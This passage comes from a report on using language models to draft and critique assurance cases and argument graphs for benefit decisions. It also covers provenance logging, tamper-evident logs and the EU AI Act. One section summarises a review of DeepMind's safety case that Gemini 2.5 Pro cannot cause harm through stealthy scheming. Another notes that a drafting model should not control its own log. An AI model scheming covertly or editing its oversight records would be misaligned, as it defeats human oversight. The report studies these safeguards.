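Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several such methods. The attempt mostly failed or gave implausible results, and the two concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Practitioners seem to share this caution. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that they preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The most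 common ways to assess confidence were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole field. For a decision record, a written list of the open doubts, with the name of the person who accepted each one, is more useful than a score, because an applicant can dispute a statement like "we assumed that she has no second job" but not a number like 0.87.

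### Doubts written by a language model

Experienced engineers usually search for defeaters by hand, and they have blind spots. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could help. GPT-4 produced 171 defeaters for parts of two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Each defeater was meant to state the flaw, where it occurred in the argument and why it mattered.

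In one of the better examples, GPT-4 objected that the accelerator argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses, and that a fault in this system could lead to a failure. A weaker objection called the effectiveness of the cruise control's radar and machine learning "uncertain" without naming the claim this affected. It did explain the doubt clearly, arguing that engineers may be unable to predict or prevent failures of a system whose inner workings they do not understand.

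Viger (2025) summarised the results in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. Three reviewers assessed the 171 defeaters and found that about 52% gave concrete information on all three points, while about 5% contained errors beyond repair, such as complete irrelevance. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. The 25% and 32% measure different things, since a practitioner may add a doubt that is only worth recording.

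The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters in that study were found only by people, and about 30% only by the model. The study can't show how many both missed, because nobody had a complete list. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably write fewer vague defeaters.

### False doubts and false assurance

An invented doubt in a model's output can do less damage than an invented reason for confidence. Viger gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a car's automated braking is safe at night. The model's answer is yes, because infrared sensors let the braking work in the dark, but the car has no such sensors. An engineer who believes the answer may approve a dangerous car. If the output had instead been a question about what happens when the infrared sensors fail, the engineer would have looked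 for the sensors, found none and dismissed the question.

The difference is smaller in a benefit office, where caution can harm the applicant. A false doubt about a refusal takes some of an official's time, but one about an approval may delay rent money for someone who qualifies, or make her look for a document that nobody needs. The office should therefore resolve as many doubts as it can from its own records before it asks her for anything.

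The number of poor doubts a model raises also matters. If it raises 40 doubts about a graph and only ten are reasonable, the official has to read 30 poor ones as well, which takes an hour and a half at three minutes each. She may start dismissing doubts without reading them and miss one that should change the decision.

Bloomfield ran into this problem when he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in the report of an engineering project called Hardens. The two lists covered similar core risks, and their differences helped clarify what was in scope. Neither list included the defeater he considered key, although they included the general class it belonged to. He warns that long lists can obscure the important issues, and that searching for defeaters with a model can be "somewhat addictive" and displace the thinking it was meant to support.

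He also experimented with a way to estimate how many doubts were still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. If one model finds n₁ doubts, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

For example, lists of 20 and 15 doubts with ten in common give an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the lists contain 25 different doubts, so about five would be missing. Bloomfield's lists suggested a total of about 70, or about 30 when he used only the 20 most important doubts. He describes the figures as speculative and not yet meaningful. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but models with similar training data tend to find the same things. That makes the overlap m too large and the estimated total N too small, so the estimate is likely to be lowest where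 the models share a blind spot.

### Grading and documenting the doubts

An office could have a program sort the doubts before an official reads them. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried this with the defeaters from Viger and colleagues' study. They first compared the grades that two human reviewers had given, on a scale from 0 to 2, for each defeater's "what", "where" and "why". Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

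κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if each reviewer had assigned the same mix of grades at random. For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%. Chance alone would have given about 57%, so kappa was −0.02. The highest value for any part was 0.44. Kappa is hard on raters who use mostly one grade, as these did, but the reviewers clearly did not share a precise standard.

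Rohlinger and colleagues then trained small classifiers, mainly on defeaters where the reviewers had agreed, and tested them mainly on those where they had not. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but the combination they judged best scored only between 0.43 and 0.69 against individual reviewers. It also gave 40 of the 42 cruise-control defeaters the top grade for their "why", so it would have removed almost nothing from an official's list. The paper presents the classifier as reducing subjectivity because it agreed with each reviewer more than they agreed with each other, but this is easy to achieve on a test set made up mainly of their disagreements. A classifier cannot learn a common standard from reviewers who do not share one, so a better first step would be to have them agree on what makes a doubt useful.

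Better records could help with that. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 requirements for documenting a defeater and turned them into a one-page form. Applied to the applicant's possible second job, a short version might contain these entries:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | She may have a second employer, which would make the income claim false |
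| Why? | The payslips cover one employer, and €81 more a month would put her over the limit |
| Who? | A language model raised the doubt, and an official reviewed it |
| When? | At the first application and at each renewal |
| Where? | The step from the payslips to the income claim |
| How? | The office checks the tax record; undeclared work remains a risk |

The "why" entry makes doubts easier to rank, because it would be empty for a vague doubt such as "the income may be wrong". The form also has room for the reasons for dismissing a doubt, which a later reviewer needs as much as the reasons for taking one seriously.

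Gohar and colleagues warn that forms do not prevent "defeater hacking", in which authors list minor doubts and leave out serious ones to make a case look robust. They applied the cards to a drone and to a molecular program, a set of molecules that carries out logical operations, but have not yet tested them with users. Forms can also introduce errors. The drone card attaches the doubt to claim C3.2, while the accompanying text calls essentially the same claim G1.2.

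### Language models as reviewers of whole cases

Instead of asking only for defeaters, an office could have a model review the entire argument. Yu and colleagues tested this with four models from 2024 and 2025 on four published assurance cases, which contained between 24 and 76 elements. The models reviewed each case by four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the argument is comprehensible, whether its structure is correct, whether it is expressed clearly and completely, and whether it withstands criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, this produced

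4 models × 4 cases × 4 criteria × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews.

Using guidelines that two researchers had agreed on beforehand, one researcher rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The models' overall averages were between 2.92 and 3.59 with a simple prompt, and improved to between 1.95 and 2.53 when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions and an example. Even with the better prompt, the reviews were generally more useful on structure than on the strength of the argument.

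| Model | Usefulness on structure | Usefulness on criticism of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.55 |

This is the opposite of what an office needs, because a fixed program can already check the structure without mistakes. In an infusion pump's safety case, for example, two different goals had the same label, G3. One had no support and the other had plenty, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. A validator would have rejected the duplicate label before the case reached any model. None of the models consistently found all duplicates, and all of them sometimes missed unsupported goals.

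The models also objected to evidence because they had not received the documents it referred to. These objections don't help an official who has those documents, so a model reviewing a benefit graph should receive the documents too.

The models also gave each case a quality score from 1 (correct) to 5 (seriously flawed). Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance, and slightly below it in nine of the 12 comparisons. An office therefore can't use such a score to decide which graphs need a closer look.

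Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the real faults in the four cases, so they could not calculate what share of them the models found or how many objections were false. The ratings measure how good the reviews seemed to one experienced reader, who could have rated a review highly even if it missed the most important fault.

### A human review of a public safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, show what people can find when they have time. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has a simple form:

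severe harm requires stealth AND situational awareness;
the model lacks stealth OR lacks situational awareness;
therefore, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way.

Stealth here means the ability to act as covertly as the most skilled humans, and situational awareness means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The conclusion follows from the premises, so checking only the logic of these three lines would reveal no errors.

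The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then used the Assurance 2.0 method to examine the case's scope, describe the system themselves and search for ways harm could occur. Two of them went through every element of the argument, one branch each, and criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case is inadequate.

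The reviewers found undefined terms at the very top of the case. They had to supply their own definition of "severe harm", which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The scope was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean use by a small research group or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and "the AI model" could include or exclude tools and long-term memory. The reviewers could not establish whether the case had informed a real decision or was a research exercise.

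The most serious fault in the reasoning concerned the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. This premise rested on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The case labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike disruption is enough to put the claim in doubt.

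The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did not show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They also tried to express the strength of the evidence in numbers. This was valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not use the results because the inputs were too subjective and the evidence overlapped. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself but had not explained why the remaining risks were acceptable.

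The review has limits. Bloomfield helped develop the method, nobody independent judged whether the listed faults were real, and no second team reviewed the case without the method for comparison. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which it may not have been written to meet. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist unpublished. Most of the faults are still easy to confirm. For example, anyone can check whether the case defines its central term.

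A benefit office could spend four person-months checking the list of required subclaims and the standard warrants that thousands of graphs share, but it can't spend that long on one application.

### Do people catch errors in machine-drafted graphs?

Neither Viger's group nor Yu's planted errors in a machine-drafted graph to count how many people would find, and the DeepMind case is not known to be machine-drafted. The nearest evidence is indirect. Engineers missed doubts that GPT-4 raised, and two reviewers often graded the same doubts differently. The DeepMind reviewers found many problems, but they had set out to show that the system was unsafe. An official who must approve 20 drafts in a morning has less time and a different aim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list automation bias, time pressure and fatigue from too many alerts among the known weaknesses of human oversight. An orderly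 argument graph could make automation bias worse.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers first assess certain questions themselves, such as how harm could occur and how strong the evidence is, so that the developer's view does not influence theirs. Before opening the draft, an official could likewise spend two minutes with the application and write down what would make an approval wrong. If she writes "second job?" and the graph does not mention one, she has found a gap. Nobody seems to have tested this with argument graphs.

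Bloomfield argues that people come to understand a system through effort, and automation may also remove that effort. He distinguishes it from the struggle with long documents and awkward tools, which automation can relieve without loss. An organisation that sees the case only as a document to deliver will try to automate both. In Bloomfield's own trial, discussing defeaters with a model helped him to understand the project, though he also noticed the temptation to scrutinise less. He does not conclude that models should be kept out.

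An official in the housing office learns little from finding payslips and copying identifiers, but she has to think about the case when she asks whether a payslip is good evidence of a waiter's income. If one model drafts the graph, a second lists the doubts and a third answers them, she can approve the result without having asked that question. The office could instead have the models find the documents and propose the doubts, and have her write the answer to each doubt that could change the decision.

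## Can an auditor reconstruct how the graph was made?

An auditor who examines the housing-benefit decision two years later will want to know which documents the model received, which program wrote each claim and who approved the result. The auditor can learn this from a provenance record if the office recorded every step as it happened. The record cannot show why the model wrote a claim, and the auditor also needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered the record.

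### The W3C PROV model

Moghaddam's design uses PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a payslip, a prompt or a draft;
- an activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as a search;
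- an agent is a person, an organisation or a running program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Four relations do most of the work.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(a, e) | Activity a made use of entity e |
| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | Activity a produced entity e |
| wasDerivedFrom(e₂, e₁) | Entity e₂ came from e₁, for example as a revision or a quotation |
| wasAssociatedWith(a, g) | Agent g had a role in activity a |

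The links run from later things to earlier ones, so an investigator can start with a result and work backwards. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. To find the error, she can follow the links from the chart to the step that drew it, then to figures grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset and a list of regions. Other links lead to Derek, who grouped the figures and drew the chart on behalf of a company, so she also knows whom to ask.

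Derivation is harder to establish than use. If an artist mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas, the activity of painting used that colour and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that colour. Similarly, a model may receive a payslip and write a claim that is not based on it. W3C does not specify how to determine whether one thing influenced another.

### The record for one claim

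The record below covers claim C2, that the applicant's mean net income is €1,520 a month. Its identifiers are invented, and it omits the time of each step.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(search-1, case-file) | The system searched the case file |
| wasGeneratedBy(R-1, search-1) | The search returned a set of excerpts, including payslips E2, E3 and E4 |
| used(draft-run, R-1) | The drafting run received these excerpts |
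| wasAssociatedWith(draft-run, model-3, prompt-12) | Version 3 of the model did the drafting, with version 12 of the prompt |
| wasGeneratedBy(C2, draft-run) | The run produced the income claim |
| wasDerivedFrom(C2, E2), and the same for E3 and E4 | The claim came from the three payslips |
| hadMember(draft-1, C2) | The first draft contained the claim |
| used(check-1, draft-1) | The validator checked that draft |
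| wasGeneratedBy(rejection-1, check-1) | It rejected the draft because the identity check was missing |
| used(repair-run, rejection-1), and the same for draft-1 and E1 | The repair started from the rejection, the first draft and the clerk's note |
| wasDerivedFrom(draft-2, draft-1) | The second draft is a revision of the first |
| hadMember(draft-2, C2) | The income claim stayed the same |
| used(check-2, draft-2) | The validator checked the second draft |
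| wasGeneratedBy(pass-2, check-2) | It accepted the second draft |
| used(approval, draft-2) | An official reviewed the second draft |
| wasGeneratedBy(graph-1, approval) | Her approval produced the official graph |
| wasAssociatedWith(approval, official-17) | The record identifies the official |
| actedOnBehalfOf(official-17, housing-office) | She acted for the housing office |

The optional third item in wasAssociatedWith is a "plan", the steps an agent intends to follow, and a prompt fits that role well. PROV also treats the model as an agent, like the official and the office.

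The rejection could easily go unrecorded. Moghaddam's list of events to log includes retrieval sets, model calls, human edits and acceptance decisions, but not rejections or rejected drafts. The algorithm also produces the provenance record only after a graph has passed, so an office that followed it literally might store only the second draft, and an auditor would have nothing to compare it with. The office should start recording at the first search and keep every draft.

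### Three questions the links can answer

Moghaddam gives three examples of what an auditor could find out from the record. For claim C2, the answers are:

1. Which evidence supports the claim? From C2, wasDerivedFrom leads to payslips E2, E3 and E4.
2. Which model wrote it? From C2, wasGeneratedBy leads to draft-run, and wasAssociatedWith leads from there to model-3 and prompt-12.
3. Who approved the result? From graph-1, wasGeneratedBy leads to the approval, and from there the links lead to official-17 and the housing office.

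The auditor can also follow the links in the opposite direction. If prompt-12 turns out to contain an outdated income limit, the auditor can find every run that used it and every claim those runs produced.

The record shows that the official approved the graph, but not how carefully she read it. PROV allows a start and an end time for each activity, so if those times show that the approval took nine seconds, the auditor has a reason to ask her about it.

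### Tracing data through the whole decision process

Much of this data passes through other systems before or after it reaches the housing office. A payslip starts in an employer's payroll system, and an approval may go on to a payment system or another agency. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the whole chain: what went into a decision, how it came about and what effects it had later. Cobbe and Singh later developed the reviewability framework with Lee.

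They compare decision provenance to tracking goods through a supply chain. A manufacturer that knows which factory made a faulty part can find the cause and recall the other products that contain it. Similarly, if a payroll company reported gross pay as net pay for a month, the housing office could use decision provenance to find every decision that relied on those payslips and warn any agency that had received the results.

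Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture such records. With disclosed provenance, programmers choose what an application records and write that into its code, so the log is focused but omits anything they didn't think of. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform records data as it moves between programs. This method misses less but can produce an enormous and confusing log. An official who overrides the model still has to write down her reasons, because neither method captures them.

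Tracing is hardest across organisations, because each has to use compatible records and be willing to share them. The records may show that an organisation was at fault, but the chance that they will clear it of blame gives it some reason to take part. Decision provenance was a research proposal, and the paper reports no test of a working system.

### What the links do not show

Even a complete record does not show why the model wrote a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace the work of AI agents, separates links by their origin. Software can log directly that a run received a payslip and produced a claim. A person or another program may later infer that the payslip supports the claim. The weakest links are those the model generates itself, such as its citations.

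In the record for C2, the software that runs the process can supply the "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" lines, but the line deriving C2 from the payslips probably repeats the model's own citation. The office should label each link with its origin so that an auditor can see the difference. Links taken from a stored chain of thought should also be labeled as coming from the model.

The record also omits anything the search failed to find, such as a letter from a café about the applicant's wages. The office can make such gaps visible by storing a list of everything in the file at the time of the search. The auditor can then compute

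documents not retrieved = documents in the file − documents in R-1.

Most of the documents on that list will be irrelevant, but a person can look through their titles. The list won't include a letter that was never added to the file.

### Detecting changes to the log

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including systems, benchmarks and standards. The published descriptions of the tracing systems reported no signatures or other protection that would reveal tampering. Going by those descriptions, the operator of such a system could edit, shorten or reorder its log. This is acceptable when engineers use their own logs to find faults, but an auditor has to rely on a log kept by someone else, such as an office that might want to delete an embarrassing entry after losing an appeal. The survey was selective and relied on what the papers described, so some systems may have protections that their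 developers did not mention.

Standard cryptographic methods can reveal such changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a sound function nobody can in practice find a different text with that hash. An office can use one to protect its log as follows:

1. A program computes the hash of the first log entry.
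2. For each later entry, it combines the new entry with the previous hash and computes the hash of both together.
3. At the end of the day, the office signs the latest hash with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine.
4. The office sends the signed hash to an outside body, such as a national audit office, which stores it with the date.

If H is the hash function, entry i has the hash

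hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. If somebody deletes the rejection of the first draft, all later hashes change. The auditor recomputes the chain and finds that its last hash no longer matches the one the outside body holds.

Without the outside copy, a dishonest insider with access to the key could delete the rejection, recompute the chain and sign it again. An insider could also remove the last few entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. Even with the copy, the method does not protect entries made since the last deposit, and it can't reveal an event that the office never logged. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, therefore recommends that an AI system proposing a change should not also control the settings of its log. In the housing office, the drafting model should not be able to edit the log or choose what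 goes into it.

An authentic log can still contain a wrong inference. One example is the false claim that the applicant earns €1,480 a month, based on her lowest payslip alone. A signed log could prove when the model wrote this claim, that the validator accepted it and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim would still be false. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat tamper protection and correctness as independent properties.

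### Can anyone repeat the run?

An auditor may be unable to rerun the model named in a log, because many organisations use models hosted by a provider, which can withdraw old versions. Even if the model is still available, a second run may produce different words, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. The auditor therefore has to rely on the stored draft.

The validator's check is easier to repeat. If the office has kept the draft, the validator's program and the version of Π in force at the time, rerunning the check must give the same result. An auditor can then confirm the rejection and the later acceptance without access to the language model.

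Some audits need the original model. For example, an auditor might use paired applications to test whether clumsy English made refusals more likely. If the model is no longer available, testing its successor reveals little about the earlier decisions. The office can run such tests while the model is in use and store the results. To allow later tests, it can also use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, along with the software and settings needed to run it. But the office would have to maintain an old system, and might have to forgo a better model that is available only from a provider.

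### Full logs and personal data

A complete log of a benefit decision contains payslips, an address, perhaps a medical letter, and every draft that quotes them. Copies may remain in several systems after the office deletes the original file. European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Wang and colleagues point out that this principle conflicts with protection against tampering, because a reviewer may need to check the material an office removes or withholds.

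They suggest that it may be enough to protect the record's structure (its nodes, links and order) without revealing its contents. The housing office could store only the hash of each payslip in the log and the payslip itself in the case file. Once the period for appeals and audits has passed, it could delete the payslip without breaking the chain.

A plain hash is not safe for short pieces of data. There are only 300,000 amounts between one cent and €3,000, so a computer could quickly hash them all and find the one that matches an income entry. The office should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, store that number with the item, and delete both together.

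After deletion, the auditor can still confirm that the model received three documents and that nobody has removed a step, but nobody can check whether the documents showed €1,520. The office has to choose a date after which privacy matters more than the ability to check. It should choose that date before an awkward case gives it a reason to delete early.

### When a document or rule changes

A graph that was right when the official approved it can become wrong. Suppose that the employer had left overtime out of the third payslip and now corrects it from €1,560 to €1,860. The applicant's mean income becomes

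(1,480 + 1,520 + 1,860) / 3 = 4,860 / 3 = €1,620,

which is above the limit of €1,600. In PROV, the corrected payslip is a new entity, E4b, which is a revision of E4. The relation wasInvalidatedBy records when and how E4 ceased to be valid. The change then spreads through the graph along the links of support.

| Node | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| E4, the third payslip | Invalid, replaced by E4b |
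| C2, her income is within the limit | False, because the new mean is €1,620 |
| C0, she qualifies for the benefit | No longer supported, because it needs all three requirements |
| A1, the payslips show all of her income | An official should review it, because the old payslip omitted overtime |
| C1 and C3, her identity and residence | Unchanged, because they rest on other evidence |
| The official's approval | Applies only to the old graph |

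A program can find most of these nodes, but it should flag them and let an official decide. C2, for example, might have survived the loss of one payslip if a tax record had also supported it. In the OntoGSN vocabulary of Momcilovic and colleagues, an author should check an element marked "in doubt" and must revise everything connected to an element marked "defeated". Users can also search for evidence added more than 180 days ago, which would help an office find payslips due for renewal.

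The support links may miss a claim that depended on the payslip without citing it. A search of the provenance links is wider, because they record everything the model received. Here it would flag every claim in the graph, since each came from a run that received either the payslips or a draft based on them. An office could start with the support links and use the wider search when a document turns out to be forged.

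A changed rule can affect thousands of graphs. If the income limit falls to €1,500 in January, the office has to find every current award whose graph contains rule R2. A decision about December remains correct because the old limit applied then. Each version of a rule therefore needs the dates it took effect and expired, or the program will reopen correct decisions.

Dykstra adds that a new model or prompt can undermine earlier evidence and approvals. If the office tested its drafts with prompt-12, the results may not hold for prompt-13, even though no individual claim has become false. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. The paper reports no measurements, but an office could easily make one by correcting a payslip in a test case and counting the hours until the system flags C2. Until then, C2 would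 appear fully supported to an official who opened the graph.

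## What do regulators and certifiers ask for?

"Certification-grade" is Moghaddam's own term for records with enough structure and traceability to support outside review. The term has no legal status, and such a graph does not give the housing office a certificate or oblige any regulator to accept it. Requirements for offices and manufacturers vary by field, and they seldom include an argument outside the traditional safety industries.

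### Who certifies what?

In a safety-case regime, the organisation that creates a risk writes the case, and a public authority usually decides whether it is good enough. The operator of a British oil platform, for example, cannot start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator remains responsible for the platform's safety after that.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces how the method spread from the British nuclear industry to newer fields such as healthcare and high-rise housing.

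| Field | Who writes the case | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites, UK | The licensed operator | The Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Offshore oil and gas, UK | The operator or owner | The offshore safety regulator, which must accept it |
| High-rise residential buildings, England | The person or company accountable for the building | The Building Safety Regulator |
| Health software in the English NHS | The manufacturer and the organisation that uses it | A clinical safety officer in each organisation |
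| Self-driving vehicles under the standard UL 4600 | The manufacturer | An independent assessor |

The health software row describes the situation closest to a benefit office's, because a public body must make a safety case for how it uses a program. But that safety case covers the program, not decisions about individual patients.

Under European product law, the manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For riskier products, a notified body (an outside organisation authorised by a national authority) first examines the design or the manufacturer's quality system. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) proposes that manufacturers give notified bodies an assurance argument for AI safety components, because a checklist written for ordinary software does not fit a trained model. The paper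 reports that UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and ISO/IEC TR 5469 already mandate such an argument, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements. UL 4600 does require a safety case, but manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

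BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems presented its part as complete, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The project team then signed off the outstanding risks on grounds that Haddon-Cave judged inadequate. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption.

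A program like Moghaddam's validator could have prevented part of this, because counting open hazards takes no judgement. A rule that every hazard needs a classification and supporting evidence would have blocked the case. But its authors could have satisfied that rule by giving each open hazard a classification and a weak reference. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway would have made that easy, and no structural check could have corrected that belief.

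Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She argued that safety analysis should instead try to show how the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that most papers on safety cases explained how to write them or gave the author's opinion of them, and few offered data on whether safety cases worked.

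The objection applies more strongly to a graph drafted by a language model. A model told to support the claim "The applicant qualifies" searches for supporting excerpts, and Moghaddam's condition on evidence encourages this. None of the five conditions requires a search for evidence against the claim.

One reply to Leveson's criticism is to make the search for objections part of the method, as eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 do with defeaters. This answers the criticism only if whoever searches has a real interest in finding objections, so the search is more credible when someone other than the argument's author does it.

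Feakins and colleagues reply differently, though they don't name Leveson. They accept that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a system. They think this happens when the case is separated from risk management. They advise engineers to start the case when development begins, use it to decide what to change, and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. This is sensible advice, but it makes the method hard to test, because if every case that fails is by definition badly made, no accident can count as evidence against safety cases.

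Bias is also possible without a safety case, since an engineer who fills in a checklist may be just as keen to tick every box. Leveson therefore identifies a weakness in safety cases but does not show that the alternatives are better.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has a good answer to whether safety cases improve safety. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha may have had causes other than safety cases. Commercial aviation reached a very good safety record mostly through prescribed objectives, so safety cases are not the only way to achieve one.

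*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, lists seven benefits that people attribute to assurance cases, with the evidence for and against each. It draws on a review of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Such interviews can show why experienced people value the method, but not how many accidents it prevented.

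*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) provides more direct evidence that finished cases contain bad reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments and found several kinds of fallacy. Three arguments are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound.

Major accidents are so rare that a simple count says little. Suppose that an industry has one on average every 20 years, and that accidents occur independently. The chance of a decade without any is then

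e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61,

even if a new safety regime has changed nothing. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster and for a whole industry at once, which leaves no similar group of companies for comparison.

The evidence for safety cases is therefore weak, consisting of before-and-after figures, individual failures and practitioners' opinions. It is weaker still for argument graphs in public administration, because no office has used them long enough to have a record. But benefit decisions would be easier to study than safety cases, because an office makes thousands of them a year. Researchers could randomly choose which decisions are drafted with a graph and compare how often the appeal body overturns decisions in each group.

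### Which AI systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* classes certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. Annex III of the Act names systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits. A system that drafts the conclusion "The applicant qualifies for the housing benefit" appears to fit that description.

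Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a preparatory task, but never a system that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, so a model that assesses an applicant's income probably profiles people. An office therefore probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that such a model only prepares work for an official. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

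The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now in force are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices;
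- 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems already in use that are intended for public authorities.

An office that starts using a system before December 2027 therefore has until 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the system's design. Replacing the drafting model could count as such a change.

Harmonised standards would help designers, because the law presumes that a system built to them meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. A team building a validator today therefore has no harmonised standard for logging or human oversight.

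The word "certification" is also misleading for benefit systems, because the provider assesses the system internally and signs its own declaration. A town that develops a system for its own use is the provider. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need assessment by a notified body. No certifier has to read a benefit system's documents first, but an outside authority may request them later.

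Locherer and colleagues describe how a notified body would assess an AI safety component in a machine under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union has since moved machinery out of the AI Act's full regime, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The case for giving assessors an argument is the same under either law.

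### How much of the Act would an argument graph satisfy?

Moghaddam writes that the design aligns with the Act's expectations on logging and human oversight. The table compares the main duties with the proposed graph, validator and provenance record, assuming the office builds them as described.

| Duty in the AI Act | What an argument graph offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9): find, assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Assumptions and uncertainties in single cases, but no assessment of the system | Not met |
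| Data governance (Article 10): suitable data for training and testing, with checks for bias | A check that each source is admissible, which does not concern training data | Not met |
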